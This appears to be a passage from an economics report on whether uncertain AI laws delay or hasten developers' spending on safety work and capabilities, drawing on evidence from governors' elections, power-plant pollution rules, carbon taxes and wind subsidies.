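The uncertainty in these models is about demand, the value of a patent or the technology itself, not about a disputed law. Where a regulator does appear, as in *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (Nguyen Huu, 2018), it accepts or refuses firms at random. The models give good reason to think that rivalry shortens the wait before firms invest, but they cannot show how close AI developers are to ignoring an uncertain rule.

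### Growth options

Uncertainty may also lead a firm to spend more than it otherwise would, if the spending is a growth option, an early investment whose main value is the chance to make larger ones later. Suppose a year of research costs 15 and lets a firm build the project that costs 100. If legislators have already agreed on a compromise that makes the project worth 110, the firm will gain 10 in a year, which is worth 9.1 today, less than the research costs. If the project is instead equally likely to be worth 150 or 70, the same research is worth 22.7, because the firm can drop the project after bad news. The project's average value is 110 in both cases, so the uncertainty alone makes the research worthwhile.

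The firm might do better still by waiting for the rule before starting the research, which would save the 15 if the rule turned out to be unfavourable. Waiting is worth 13.8 in this example, compared with 7.7 for starting now. Starting now is better if there is more than about a 44% chance that a rival will take the opportunity in the meantime. It is also better, even with no rival, if the research costs less than about 3.8, because the firm then loses more from the year's delay than it would spend on the research.

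In *Strategic Growth Options* (1998), Kulatilaka and Perotti developed the part of this argument that depends on rivals. A firm that invests early can better exploit later opportunities, and it may deter competitors from entering or persuade them to "make room". When that advantage is large, more uncertainty encourages early investment, because the firm could win a bigger share of a bigger market if things go well. A developer that trains an intermediate model or assembles a research team in 2026 may be gaining this kind of advantage.

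Waiting is also less useful for research because, although a firm can wait to see what a legislature will do, it usually has to try an idea to find out whether it works.

### Research spending before governors' elections

The best evidence comes from elections for state governor, which economists have also used to study capital spending. Atanassov, Julio and Leng (2024), in *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty*, compared American companies' research and development (R&D) spending around close races. The races work as a natural experiment because companies cannot choose when they happen. R&D spending rose, especially in high-tech and politically sensitive industries.

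A 2015 draft of *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty* put the average rise in R&D spending in election years at 4.6%. That figure covers all 437 elections for governor in 48 states between 1976 and 2013, of which 99 were close, with a winning margin under five percentage points. The average company in the sample spent 8.3% of its assets on R&D each year, so a 4.6% rise is about 0.4 percentage points. R&D rose by 15.0% in politically sensitive industries, compared with 2.4% elsewhere. The increase came mostly from close races and disappeared the year after the election.

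Governors who want another term might also boost the economy before an election, which could raise R&D even if uncertainty had no effect. Term-limited governors have less reason to do so, yet in the draft R&D rose more before elections in which the governor had to step down. The rise was also larger for firms with more competitors, more opportunities to grow, or products that take a long time to develop. Rivalry and growth options would both produce this pattern.

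*Political Uncertainty and Investment* found that capital investment moved the other way, falling before governors' elections. Julio co-wrote both the R&D study and, with Yook, the study of national elections, so the contrast does not come from two camps of economists with different methods. The same kind of uncertainty appears to delay investment in buildings and machines while bringing research forward.

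The 2015 draft cites earlier studies in which firms with volatile cash flows spent less on R&D, and German manufacturers cut R&D when sales of new products became harder to predict. Atanassov and colleagues objected that risky research can itself make a firm's results volatile, so those studies may have cause and effect the wrong way round. Studying uncertainty around elections avoids that problem, because a firm's research doesn't determine when elections happen.

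A more recent study supports the finding but complicates the explanation. *Why Do Companies Hire More Skilled Workers During Political Uncertainty?* (Liu, 2026) found that close governors' elections between 2010 and 2019 led American public companies to advertise more jobs for graduates, experienced staff and people with scientific or technical skills, while total hiring barely changed. Many of the extra jobs were in nearby states without a close election, so firms were partly avoiding the uncertainty, much as Falk and Shelton found for manufacturing. Avoiding uncertainty this way would be harder under a federal AI law.

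New companies may respond differently from established ones. *The effect of regime change on entrepreneurship* studied governors' elections from 2004 to 2022 and found that people founded fewer growth-oriented businesses after the challenging party narrowly won, though the number later partly recovered. The study measures the effect of a change of party after the vote rather than uncertainty before it. Still, if political upheaval always made growth options more attractive, one would expect more of these businesses.

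### Safety research and data centres

The election evidence distinguishes research from capital investment, not capabilities from safety. Some safety work, such as alignment research and the design of new tests, is R&D. A developer that starts this work early may be able to release a powerful model under a strict law while its competitors are still working out how to comply, so the growth-option argument can apply to safety research too. It applies most clearly to small projects. In the example above, a firm with no rivals started at once only if the research cost less than about 4% of the project it made possible. A small team studying how to monitor models might fall below that threshold, but a large programme would need another reason to start early.

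Audit preparations are a poor growth option because they allow a company to comply with only one law and open no other opportunities if that law is overturned. Of all the spending in the Illinois case, they fit this view best.

Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned enormous spending for 2026 while federal AI law was unsettled, even though the election studies suggest that companies would delay capital investments such as data centres. One explanation is rivalry. Another is that the laws under discussion would hardly change the value of a data centre. If a data centre costs 100 to build and would be worth 105 under the strict law and 115 under the lax one, its owner would profit either way and would have no reason to wait, even without rivals. The value of an audit programme depends far more on the law, so uncertain rules could delay safety work without delaying capabilities.

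To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare developers that face the same rule but different amounts of competition. A developer with a secure lead should delay a new model more than one with close competitors if competition is the right explanation, but the two should behave alike if exposure to the rule is. Nobody has published such a comparison for AI.

The claim that rivals do not compete over safety is also too simple, because customers may prefer a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competition among companies that build products on an AI provider's system and finds that it generally raises spending on safety. Weeds pointed out that a shortage of skilled workers can make early investment more valuable. Few people can audit a frontier model, so a developer that waits until late 2027 may find that other companies have already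 hired them.

Weeds also noted that a firm has more reason to delay if it can learn from its rivals' research. When one developer publishes a method for detecting deception in models, others can use it without paying for the research. To the extent that developers share safety results more freely than the techniques behind their best products, they have more reason to delay safety research, including research that is useful under any law.

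### Doubt that lasts for years

Firms may wait years to learn which AI rules will apply, whereas an election settles who will be governor on a known date. A longer wait gives rivals more time. Suppose a rival has a 30% chance of taking the new model's market in each year the developer waits, and the other figures in the two-project example stay the same. Starting either project now is worth 10.

| Years until the rule is settled | Worth of waiting: audit programme | Worth of waiting: new model |
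|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 20.7 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 2.6 |

The developer would delay both projects if it expected the rule to be decided within a year. If the decision was three years away, it would build the model now but still delay the audit programme. With these figures, it would start the audit programme immediately only if it expected the rule to stay undecided for more than nine years. A risk of losing the model's market that is too small to change the developer's plans during an election campaign could therefore lead it to build the model immediately during a long dispute in Congress.

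Stokey's model suggests a limit to this, because firms in it barely hold back investment when a change has no set date and is unlikely to come soon. That would apply to safety as well as capabilities. The Illinois Act also limits how long large developers can wait for a federal answer. Unless a court or Congress intervenes first, those still waiting when the Act's main duties begin in 2028 will be breaking state law.

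## The view that the threat of rules brings safety investment forward

A developer that waits for lawmakers to settle a rule may lack the staff, tests and records that the rule requires. Firms that see this risk may spend on safety before any law forces them to, as a precaution or because they need a long time to prepare. They may also hope to prevent or shape the law, or to gain legal protection by signing an official code.

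### Insurance against being caught unprepared

In the earlier examples, a developer that put off its testing and audit programme lost only time. Now suppose that it also loses 28 when the strict rule arrives, because it has to delay a product, outbid others for scarce auditors or pay a fine. Its gain under that rule falls from 50 to 22, so at even odds waiting is worth 0.5 × 22 / 1.1 = 10, which is no more than starting now is worth.

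| Chance of the strict rule | Worth of starting now | Worth of waiting, no further loss | Worth of waiting, further loss of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −10 | 11.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 10 | 22.7 | 10 |
| 75% | 30 | 34.1 | 15 |
| 100% | 50 | 45.5 | 20 |

With the further loss, the advantage of starting now keeps growing as the strict rule becomes more likely, all the way to certainty, even though doubt about the rule shrinks once its probability passes 50%. So the chance of a strict rule, rather than doubt about it, gives the developer a reason to hurry.

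The fines in Illinois, at most $1 million for a first violation, are too small to bring safety investment forward on their own. If the programme cost $100 million, the further loss would have to be $28 million. Lost customers, lawsuits or a delayed product would have to make up the rest. The threat is greater under the EU's AI Act, where a provider of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion.

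A developer may also be able to protect itself against the threatened rule without carrying out the whole programme. If it has an even chance of losing 28 in a year, the expected loss is worth 12.7 today. It would pay up to that amount for a smaller step that removed the threat, such as drafting a plan and reserving an auditor, and could then put off the rest. A threatened rule may therefore bring forward cheap preparation but leave expensive testing until later.

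### Work that takes a long time

A firm benefits from waiting only until the last date it can start and still be ready. The main Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2028. A developer that needs six months to build a testing programme can watch the new Congress until mid-2027 before deciding, but one that needs thirteen months has to decide in December 2026, before the new Congress has met.

In 1996 the economists Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange added such a delay to a model of irreversible investment. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified their model so that it could be solved exactly. When the delay is short, uncertainty reduces investment, as in the standard theory. When the delay is long enough, a little uncertainty increases investment and a lot reduces it. The range over which uncertainty increases investment widens as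 the delay grows. A firm that waits for good news before it starts building will miss some of the good times, while a firm that is already building can profit from them.

*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* describes an extreme case. If the delay is long enough and the firm cares as much about future profits as present ones, it builds at the same time and on the same scale as it would with no uncertainty.

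This gives developers a reason to start early on slow work, such as alignment research or training people to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but almost no reason to hurry with a disclosure statement that a few lawyers could write in a month. Data centres are also slow to build, so the same reasoning can bring capability investment forward. Nobody has measured how long the delay would have to be to bring forward either kind of AI investment.

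### Acting first to head off or shape a law

Firms may also spend early to stop a law from being proposed. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) describes this as a game between polluting firms and the public. The firms first decide how much to clean up, and citizens then decide whether to campaign for a law. Because campaigning takes time and money, citizens will accept a voluntary standard somewhat weaker than the one they could win, so the firms can clean up just enough to keep them from campaigning.

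The strategy works only under certain conditions, which Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) set out in an earlier version. If citizens find it too hard to organise, firms face no threat and do nothing. If organising is very easy, satisfying the public may cost firms more than fighting the law. The clean-up must also be binding, for example because a firm builds it into its equipment. OpenAI's pledge of computing power to a safety team would not have met this condition, since the team never received the computing power. Each firm would also prefer the others to clean up, so the strategy works in more cases when firms can agree on a common standard.

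A campaign may also fail to produce a law. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, worked out what an industry does in that case. Suppose the law would set a standard of 100 and cost the industry 100. Costs rise with the square of the standard, so meeting half of it would cost 25. Campaigning costs an advocacy group as much as 10 units of protection are worth to it. The group will therefore campaign only if the chance of success, multiplied by the extra protection it would win, is more than 10. Their formula then gives these results:

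| Chance that the law passes | Voluntary standard needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that standard | Expected cost of facing the law | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 33 | 11 | 15 | Regulates itself |
| 50% | 80 | 64 | 50 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 89 | 79 | 90 | Regulates itself |

When the law has less than a 10% chance of passing, nobody campaigns and the industry does nothing. As the threat grows, the industry can start regulating itself, stop, and start again. Lyon and Maxwell suggested that an industry might act early in the life of an issue and again when a law is close.

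They also made the industry less sure how costly the group would find a campaign, while keeping the average cost the same. This added uncertainty raised the voluntary standard from 64% to 74% of what the law would require when the average cost was high, but lowered it from 90% to 78% when the average cost was low. In theory, then, whether uncertainty encourages early action depends on how costly the group is expected to find a campaign.

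Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose releases were not limited by American regulation at the time. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. They were lower, per dollar of goods shipped, in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, even after the researchers corrected for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership. However, membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of a law, because environmentalists may also influence companies as customers, employees and neighbours.

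*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict environmental rules, especially when every company in the industry joined. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public can still gain when voluntary action replaces a law, because it avoids the cost of a political fight. But protection may end up even further from the ideal level than it would have been under the law.

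Some firms want a law if it would benefit them. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon contrasted chemical makers that used voluntary action to discourage rules with DuPont, which used it to encourage rules that would raise its rivals' costs. An AI developer with a large testing programme could benefit in the same way from a law that required its competitors to build one. Developers can no longer prevent the state laws on frontier AI, but they can still try to influence federal legislation.

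### Signing a code for legal safety

The EU's AI Act imposes broad duties on providers of general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out specific measures for meeting them. These cover transparency, copyright and, for the most powerful models, safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but providers that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must demonstrate compliance by other means. Signing therefore reduces uncertainty about what the Act requires, but not about whether legislators will change it.

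OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. A firm that wants legal safety may therefore sign or stay out, depending on whether it expects the Code to limit its obligations or add to them. Legal safety is also a reason to sign only if there is a binding law behind the code and the regulator gives signatories credit for following it.

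A developer that already did most of what the Code describes could sign it and hardly change its safety investment, so a signature is not a measure of how much a company spent.

An older American scheme shows that regulators do reward companies that volunteer. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to join its 33/50 programme and cut their releases of the same 17 chemicals that Maxwell and colleagues studied. Sam and Innes (2004) found that companies joined partly because they expected less scrutiny from regulators, and that they received it. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for other chemicals that companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues pointed out that the programme could also have signalled a greater threat of federal rules, so that threat may explain some of the fall. If regulators relax their scrutiny of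 AI companies that sign a code, the public gains only if those companies also do more to prevent harm.

### A carbon tax that has not arrived

Research on climate policy gives a more detailed estimate of how the threat of a rule changes investment. Fried, Novan and Peterman (2022), in *Climate Policy Transition Risk and the Macroeconomy*, modelled an American economy with no carbon tax, where investors think one may come. Each year there is a 13% chance of the government introducing a tax of $51 per ton of carbon dioxide, or a 75% chance within ten years. They compared this economy with one in which nobody expects a tax.

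| Outcome | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|
| Ratio of fossil to clean capital | −8.86% |
| Total capital | −0.79% |
| Output | −0.34% |
| Carbon emissions | −2.12% |

Fossil capital includes coal boilers and petrol engines, and clean capital includes wind turbines and energy-saving equipment. The threat changed the mix of the two considerably and slightly reduced total capital. The model describes an economy in a steady state, so yearly investment falls in line with total capital. The tax itself would cut emissions by about 20%, roughly ten times as much as the threat did. A small but certain tax of $4.91 would have produced the same cut as the threat at about half the cost to households.

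These figures come from a simulation, and the 75% is an assumption. Fried and colleagues checked it against the fees that some companies charge their own divisions for carbon. A firm in the model would charge itself $8.84 per ton, about half the median fee of $18 in a survey. The researchers expected real fees to be higher, since companies that adopt them may also want to look green.

The model helps separate the effect of the expected tax from the effect of uncertainty about it. A 13% chance of a $51 tax is an expected tax of about $6.60. In a simple version of the model, in which investors do not mind risk, the threat has exactly the same effect as a certain tax of that size, so uncertainty adds nothing. In the full version, the threat shifts the mix of capital as much as a certain tax of $8.84 would. By that comparison, the expected tax accounts for about three quarters of the shift. Part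 of the rest arises because cautious investors hedge against the outcome they fear most.

If investors think the tax is unlikely to arrive, the effect nearly disappears. At a 5% chance within ten years, a firm in the model would charge itself only 41 cents per ton. Expecting repeal after the tax has begun weakens the effect much less. Even if investors know that any tax will last only a year, the ratio of fossil to clean capital still falls by 6.62%, because the tax is most expensive in its first year, when firms are stuck with the equipment they chose beforehand. By this reasoning, firms that expect an AI law to apply briefly have much more reason to prepare than firms that expect legislators to drop it before it starts, as Colorado did with its first AI act.

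Evidence from climate policy probably overstates how far the threat of rules would shift AI investment towards safety, because a testing programme cannot replace a data centre the way a wind turbine can replace a coal boiler. When Fried and colleagues made clean and fossil energy much harder to substitute for each other in their model, the ratio fell by only 3.13%. In the simple version of the model, the threat can even reduce clean investment if the two are poor enough substitutes. The threat of a law that would make AI less profitable might likewise lead developers to cut spending on both capabilities and safety, with a smaller cut to safety.

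Other research has also found a fall in total investment. Equitable Growth's *The unintended macroeconomic effects of U.S. climate policy uncertainty* (2026) describes a study that found rising uncertainty about American climate policy reduced output, investment and employment. This is evidence against uncertainty by itself making firms invest sooner, though firms could still have shifted towards cleaner equipment while investing less overall.

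### Winning a budget inside AI companies

The evidence from AI itself is about how staff persuade their managers. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry staff who work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI. In several, staff used existing and expected laws, including the EU's AI Act, to argue for money and support. They presented their work as a condition of selling in regulated markets rather than an ethical extra. This argument was especially effective in companies that already had legal and compliance departments. Deng and colleagues conclude that the prospect of regulation often leads companies to write internal policies, create specialist jobs and set up reviews before anyone enforces a rule.

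None of this evidence measures spending. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. An employee who cited the AI Act and got a budget cannot know whether managers would have approved it anyway. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development, so the argument evidently has limits. Most of the 161 studies also dealt with older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues called for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The review makes it plausible that expected rules help safety teams at those companies, but it does not show by how much.

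Some of the money may go to paperwork that does not improve safety. Deng and colleagues warned of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees, documents and reviews that satisfy a regulator but do not change what it builds. In studies of finance, hiring and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

How much a firm's safety spending reduces risk probably depends on why the firm is spending. A developer that wants to discourage a law needs something to show politicians and the public, and a well-written policy may be enough, whereas a developer that expects an auditor to examine its test results has to run the tests.

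## Energy: pollution controls and clean power under doubtful rules

American power companies have often had to decide whether to buy pollution controls while courts were still reviewing the rule that required them. The equipment is expensive, its owner cannot recover the money, and it earns little unless the rule survives. Buying it is the closest parallel to an AI developer's preparations for an audit among the investments that economists have measured. Uncertainty about the rule could have led companies to wait for the courts' decision, or the threat of the rule could have led them to buy early. Power plants report their emissions and equipment to the government, so economists could check which happened and estimate whether settling a rule sooner would have reduced pollution.

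### Scrubbers and a lawsuit

In 2005 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule, which aimed to cut sulphur dioxide from coal plants in 28 eastern states. Plants already had to hand over one permit for each ton they emitted. From January 2010, plants in those states would have to hand over two per ton, though permits from earlier years would still cover a full ton each. A plant that cut its emissions early could therefore save its spare permits for the stricter years or sell them.

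Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the covered region, challenged their inclusion in court, arguing that their pollution did not significantly affect the air in other states. Until the court ruled in December 2008, plants in these three states had one more way to escape the rule than plants elsewhere in the region. Other lawsuits threatened the whole rule, but they probably created about the same doubt for every covered plant.

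A plant could respond by installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas and is expensive to build but cheap to run. It could also switch to low-sulphur coal, which needs little new equipment but costs more to burn, or keep polluting and buy permits. An owner can stop buying low-sulphur coal or permits at short notice, but cannot recover the cost of a scrubber.

Dorsey (2017), in *Waiting on the Courts*, compared coal-burning units in the three states with units in the rest of the region. Among those without a scrubber in 2004, units in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have one by 2009. Their owners relied more on permits and seem to have bought coal with less sulphur, though the evidence on coal is statistically weaker. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), reports that plants less likely to face the rule reduced their pollution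 by 13% less on average.

The court exempted Minnesota from the rule but kept Florida and Texas under it. Scrubbers take one to two years to install, and in 2010 units in Florida and Texas were more likely to add one than units in the other covered states. Plants in the three states also switched back to higher-sulphur coal. None of the nine Minnesota units that still lacked scrubbers installed one in 2010 or 2011. Investment paused and then caught up where the rule survived, as in Stokey's model of a tax change with a known date.

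The published article estimates, with hindsight, that the delay cost $124 million. Many owners in Florida and Texas paid for permits while they waited and then had to buy scrubbers anyway. Owners in Minnesota gained by waiting because they avoided buying scrubbers they ended up not needing. An owner in Texas who waited may have made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

Plants in the three states might have behaved differently even without the lawsuit. They were already cleaner, and about 40% of their units had scrubbers in 2004, compared with 15% in the rest of the region. Dorsey matched each of the 81 units in the three states with a similar unit elsewhere and still found that those in the three states cut emissions by less. The gap also remained among companies that ran plants both inside and outside the three states. It had not appeared when plants prepared for an earlier sulphur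 rule that took effect in 2000.

The lawsuit created doubt by making the rule less likely to apply, so it is harder to tell whether the owners were reacting to the doubt or to the lower chance of the rule applying. With the values in the earlier worked example, an owner who gave the rule a better than 37.5% chance would expect a scrubber to pay for itself but might still wait for the court. An owner who gave it a lower chance would reject the scrubber even if they had to decide immediately. Dorsey could not say how far the lawsuit had lowered the rule's chances, only that they were lower than in the other covered states and higher than in states outside the rule.

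The delay was smaller at plants whose prices a regulator sets. These plants can often add the cost of a scrubber to their customers' bills, so they lose less if the rule is later overturned. In Dorsey's draft, the effect on emissions at these plants was about a third of that at plants that sold power at market prices, although the comparison relies entirely on plants in Texas. AI developers are more like the plants that sell at market prices, since no regulator guarantees that their customers will pay for an audit programme.

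### When settling a rule early increases pollution

Dorsey's results suggest that power plants in Florida and Texas would have installed scrubbers sooner if the ruling had come earlier. But a study of a later rule found that resolving the uncertainty early could have made the air dirtier.

The EPA completed its Mercury and Air Toxics Standards in 2012. Coal-fired generators had until 2015 to comply, and many received extensions to 2016. They could not buy permits instead, so owners' main choices were to install controls or close the plant. Several states sued, and in 2014 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. In 2015 the Court told the EPA to justify the rule better but left it in force.

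*Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2025) uses generator owners' decisions to estimate how likely those owners thought the federal mercury rule was to take effect. Eight states had their own mercury rules, which were almost certain to last. The paper compares owners in those states with owners who faced only the federal rule, because the first group shows how generators behave when a rule is not in doubt. The August 2024 draft gives the results for each year.

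| Year | Owners' estimated odds of enforcement | Generators that installed controls | Generators that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 100% | 2 | 23 |
| 2013 | 74% | 1 | 18 |
| 2014 | 43% | 2 | 7 |
| 2015 | 100% | 9 | 21 |

The odds come partly from the decisions in the other two columns, so the table is not independent proof that doubt caused the lull in 2014. The 43% also has a standard error of 18 percentage points, and Gowrisankaran and colleagues were cautious about the 2012 figure. But the timing fits both the court case and the theory that firms delay irreversible decisions when they expect to learn more.

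Most of the decisions they put off were closures. Natural gas had become so cheap that many coal generators barely made money. The researchers estimated that the average generator in their sample earned about $17 million a year, while controls that met the federal rule cost about $883 million. Over the four years, 69 generators closed and only 14 installed controls.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues explained why an earlier decision could have closed fewer plants, even though doubt seems to have delayed closures. In their example, a pollution control costs $200 million and the Supreme Court has an even chance of upholding the rule. An owner must decide whether to close a plant or keep it open and install the control if the Court upholds the rule.

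Suppose the plant would be worth $150 million without the rule. If the owner has to choose before the Court decides, the expected cost of the control is $100 million. That leaves an expected profit of $50 million, so the plant stays open. If the Court decides first and upholds the rule, the owner closes the plant, because the $200 million control costs more than the plant is worth. An early ruling therefore raises the chance of closure from zero to 50%.

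A plant worth $50 million has an expected loss of $50 million if it stays open, so its owner will close it if the decision must be made before the ruling. If the Court rules first, the owner will close the plant only if the rule survives, which lowers the chance of closure from 100% to 50%. The table also includes a third plant, which is valuable enough to stay open whatever happens.

| Worth of the plant without the rule | Owner decides before the ruling | Owner decides after the ruling |
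|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Closes | Closes half the time |
| $150 million | Stays open | Closes half the time |
| $250 million | Stays open | Stays open |

An early ruling makes the owners of the $50 million plant and the $150 million plant each $25 million better off on average, because they never pay for controls they later regret or close a plant they could have kept open. The effect on the public depends on the plant. If the Court strikes down the rule early, the $50 million plant stays open and runs without controls, whereas its owner would have closed it if the rule were still undecided.

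Many real generators resembled the $50 million plant. Gowrisankaran and colleagues simulated the industry with owners learning the rule's fate in either 2012 or 2016. They kept the chance of enforcement at about 79% in both cases, so only the date of the decision changed. The earlier decision raised profits by $1.39 billion. It also raised sulphur dioxide emissions, which fall when plants control mercury, by 6.6% over thirty years. The added pollution caused between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion in damage. Counting only profits and this damage, the country might have gained as much as $740 million or lost as much as $390 million.

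Slightly fewer generators installed controls with an early decision, an average of 13.0 compared with 13.8 without one. This is probably because some owners who were still waiting for a decision bought controls as a precaution, which owners don't do once they know a rule won't take effect. Gowrisankaran and colleagues found that an early decision would have reduced pollution if closure had been unlikely, so their result doesn't support keeping firms in doubt in general.

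The same reasoning applies to the audit programme in the earlier examples. A developer that put the chance of the strict rule at 75%, and would lose a further 28 if the rule caught it unprepared, started its programme immediately. If legislators had settled the rule that day, it would have started only if they had chosen the strict version, a 75% chance. A developer with even odds and no further loss would have waited a year and then had a 50% chance of building the programme. An early decision would not change that chance but would bring any programme forward by a year. Whether early clarity about an AI law increases protection therefore depends on how many developers are waiting and how many are already preparing.

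### Clean power in states that had reversed a law

A firm may also doubt a rule already in force because the same legislature has abandoned others. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 American states passed laws opening their electricity industries to competition, and eight later repealed them, according to *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011). Many states also required power companies to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources.

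Fabrizio used the earlier repeals as a sign that a state might drop its renewable rule too. After a renewable rule passed, yearly additions of renewable capacity rose by about 176 megawatts in states with no earlier repeal and by about 63 megawatts in states with one. These figures are simple averages from a draft of the paper. The published version, *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio 2013), confirms that firms invested less in states with a history of repeal. Fabrizio told The Daily Free Press, a Boston University student newspaper, that the study found no significant effect of renewable rules in those states after allowing for other differences.

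With only eight repeals, some unknown difference between the states could still explain part of the gap. Fabrizio found no sign that renewable investment had been on a different path beforehand or that the renewable rules themselves differed. The result also held when Fabrizio predicted repeals from features of state government, such as whether voters elect utility regulators.

In the 2011 version, a state's history of repeal reduced investment aimed at meeting its own renewable target, but not investment aimed at demand in the surrounding region. A wind farm that can sell to several states loses less when one of them repeals its law. Similarly, an AI developer loses less from a repeal if it has invested in a safety framework that several states accept rather than in records for Illinois auditors.

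The study suggests that Colorado may have weakened its replacement AI act by repealing the first one before it took effect. Companies could reasonably prepare less for the new act, even if its supporters expect it to last. The same problem arises in energy. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that when the federal government rolled back greenhouse-gas rules in early 2026, an investor at Trillium Asset Management warned of a "whiplash effect" if the next administration brought them back.

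### A subsidy with an expiry date

Doubt about the federal tax credit for wind power had the opposite effect. Since 1992 the credit has paid wind farms for each unit of electricity they produce in their first ten years. Congress repeatedly renewed it for short periods, sometimes after letting it lapse. A wind farm that began operating before the deadline kept the credit for the full ten years, even if Congress did not renew it.

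That gave investors a reason to hurry, as Hassett and Metcalf's work on tax credits would predict. In *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, Chen (2024) compared investors deciding in 2011 with those after 2015, when the government had committed to the credit for several years, and estimated from this that the 2011 investors saw only about a 30% chance of renewal. If investors had been certain of renewal, they would have started 52.7% fewer projects in 2011 and about 24% more per year from 2012 to 2018.

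Almost the same number of wind farms would have been built over the whole period. But turbines were improving quickly, so the delayed projects would have used better ones. Certainty would have increased total output by 8.7% and brought society a net benefit of $5.9 billion, even though some of the clean power would have arrived later.

Chen also separated the effect of doubt from the effect of a smaller expected subsidy. In one simulation, investors faced the same average chance of renewal as before but learned the outcome before deciding whether to build. This produced only 14% of the benefit of making renewal certain. The other 86% came from raising the subsidy investors expected. In Fried and colleagues' simulated carbon tax, the expected tax also explained most of the shift towards clean equipment. People who blame uncertainty for weak investment may therefore often be describing low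 expectations. A safety law that companies expect Congress to override is weaker on average, and an early decision to override it would not help.

Current AI laws contain little that resembles the wind credit. If a legislature let developers that prepared early keep easier terms, the experience with wind farms suggests that developers would act sooner but might commit their programmes to methods that soon became outdated.

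### Which way the doubt points

Studies of single rules and subsidies cover only a few firms, so economists have studied a wider group by applying the newspaper method of Baker and colleagues to climate policy. Basaglia, Berestycki and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firms' and Investors' Behavior*, used about three decades of American data. When climate policy became more uncertain, firms in industries that emit a lot of carbon dioxide cut capital spending, jobs and R&D. They also filed fewer patents, particularly for clean technology.

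This conflicts with the evidence that companies raised their R&D spending before elections for governor. One explanation is that elections create doubt about many policies at once, and most research can be profitable under several of them. Research into cleaner production is profitable mainly if climate policy gets stricter, so doubt about that policy removes much of the reason to do it. If this is right, general research on AI models would continue during a fight over AI law, but companies would do less of the research that only a safety rule would reward.

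The effect of uncertainty also depends on whether climate policy is advancing or failing, according to a January 2022 draft by Basaglia and colleagues. Firms reacted more strongly when the news pointed towards stricter rules. When uncertainty came from setbacks to climate policy, its effects on outcomes such as R&D, jobs and share prices could be positive. This is a draft result, but it suggests that carbon-intensive firms were responding partly to the prospect of higher costs, and were relieved when it faded.

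Other indices give similar results for investment. Palikhe, Schaur and Sims (2024), in *Environmental Policy Uncertainty*, found that investment fell in industries sensitive to environmental policy. Berestycki, Carattini and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and assessing the effects of climate policy uncertainty*, used international data and found that the fall was concentrated in polluting industries and capital-intensive companies. Like the wider newspaper index, these measures may partly reflect a weak economy. Basaglia and colleagues (2025) reported that the effect they found was distinct from general economic policy uncertainty and from actual changes in climate policy.

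*The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* found that higher uncertainty reduced emissions as well as output. As with the coal plants that closed, the environment can benefit when firms do less of a harmful activity, even if they also spend less on making it cleaner.

In a 2022 draft, Brooke Wang reported that companies responded to uncertain climate policy by adopting pollution-control equipment, contrary to what real options theory predicts. In the same periods, the EPA was more likely to penalize polluting companies, and large investors sold more of those companies' shares, so the companies had reasons to act that did not depend on the next climate law. An AI developer that faces lawsuits or worried customers might likewise improve its testing during a long dispute in Congress.

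Studies like these also have to allow for construction time. Renewable sources produced a record 26% of American electricity in 2025, although the government had cut support for them. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Renewable Energy Tax Credit Policy Should Reflect Sector Reality* (2026) says that many of the projects that opened in 2025 probably got their funding under the earlier, more generous policy. Data centres that open in 2026 may similarly reflect what companies believed about AI law when they approved the projects.

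### From coal plants to AI developers

A coal plant owner knew what a scrubber would do and roughly what it would cost. The owner learned whether the plant needed one by waiting for the court to rule. An AI developer that waits may learn what the law requires and also find that other researchers have developed better tests, much as wind investors who waited got better turbines. Legal certainty would remove only the first reason to wait. If every developer waited for better tests, fewer people would be working on them.

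Emissions are also easy to measure. Monitors on American coal plants record them every hour, so the EPA could see that low-sulphur coal reduced pollution even at plants without scrubbers. A developer unsure about the Illinois Act might choose similarly flexible measures, such as hiring outside testers for a few months instead of building its own team. But no instrument measures how much this lowers the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon. A cheap substitute might do almost as much good as a permanent programme or almost none, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

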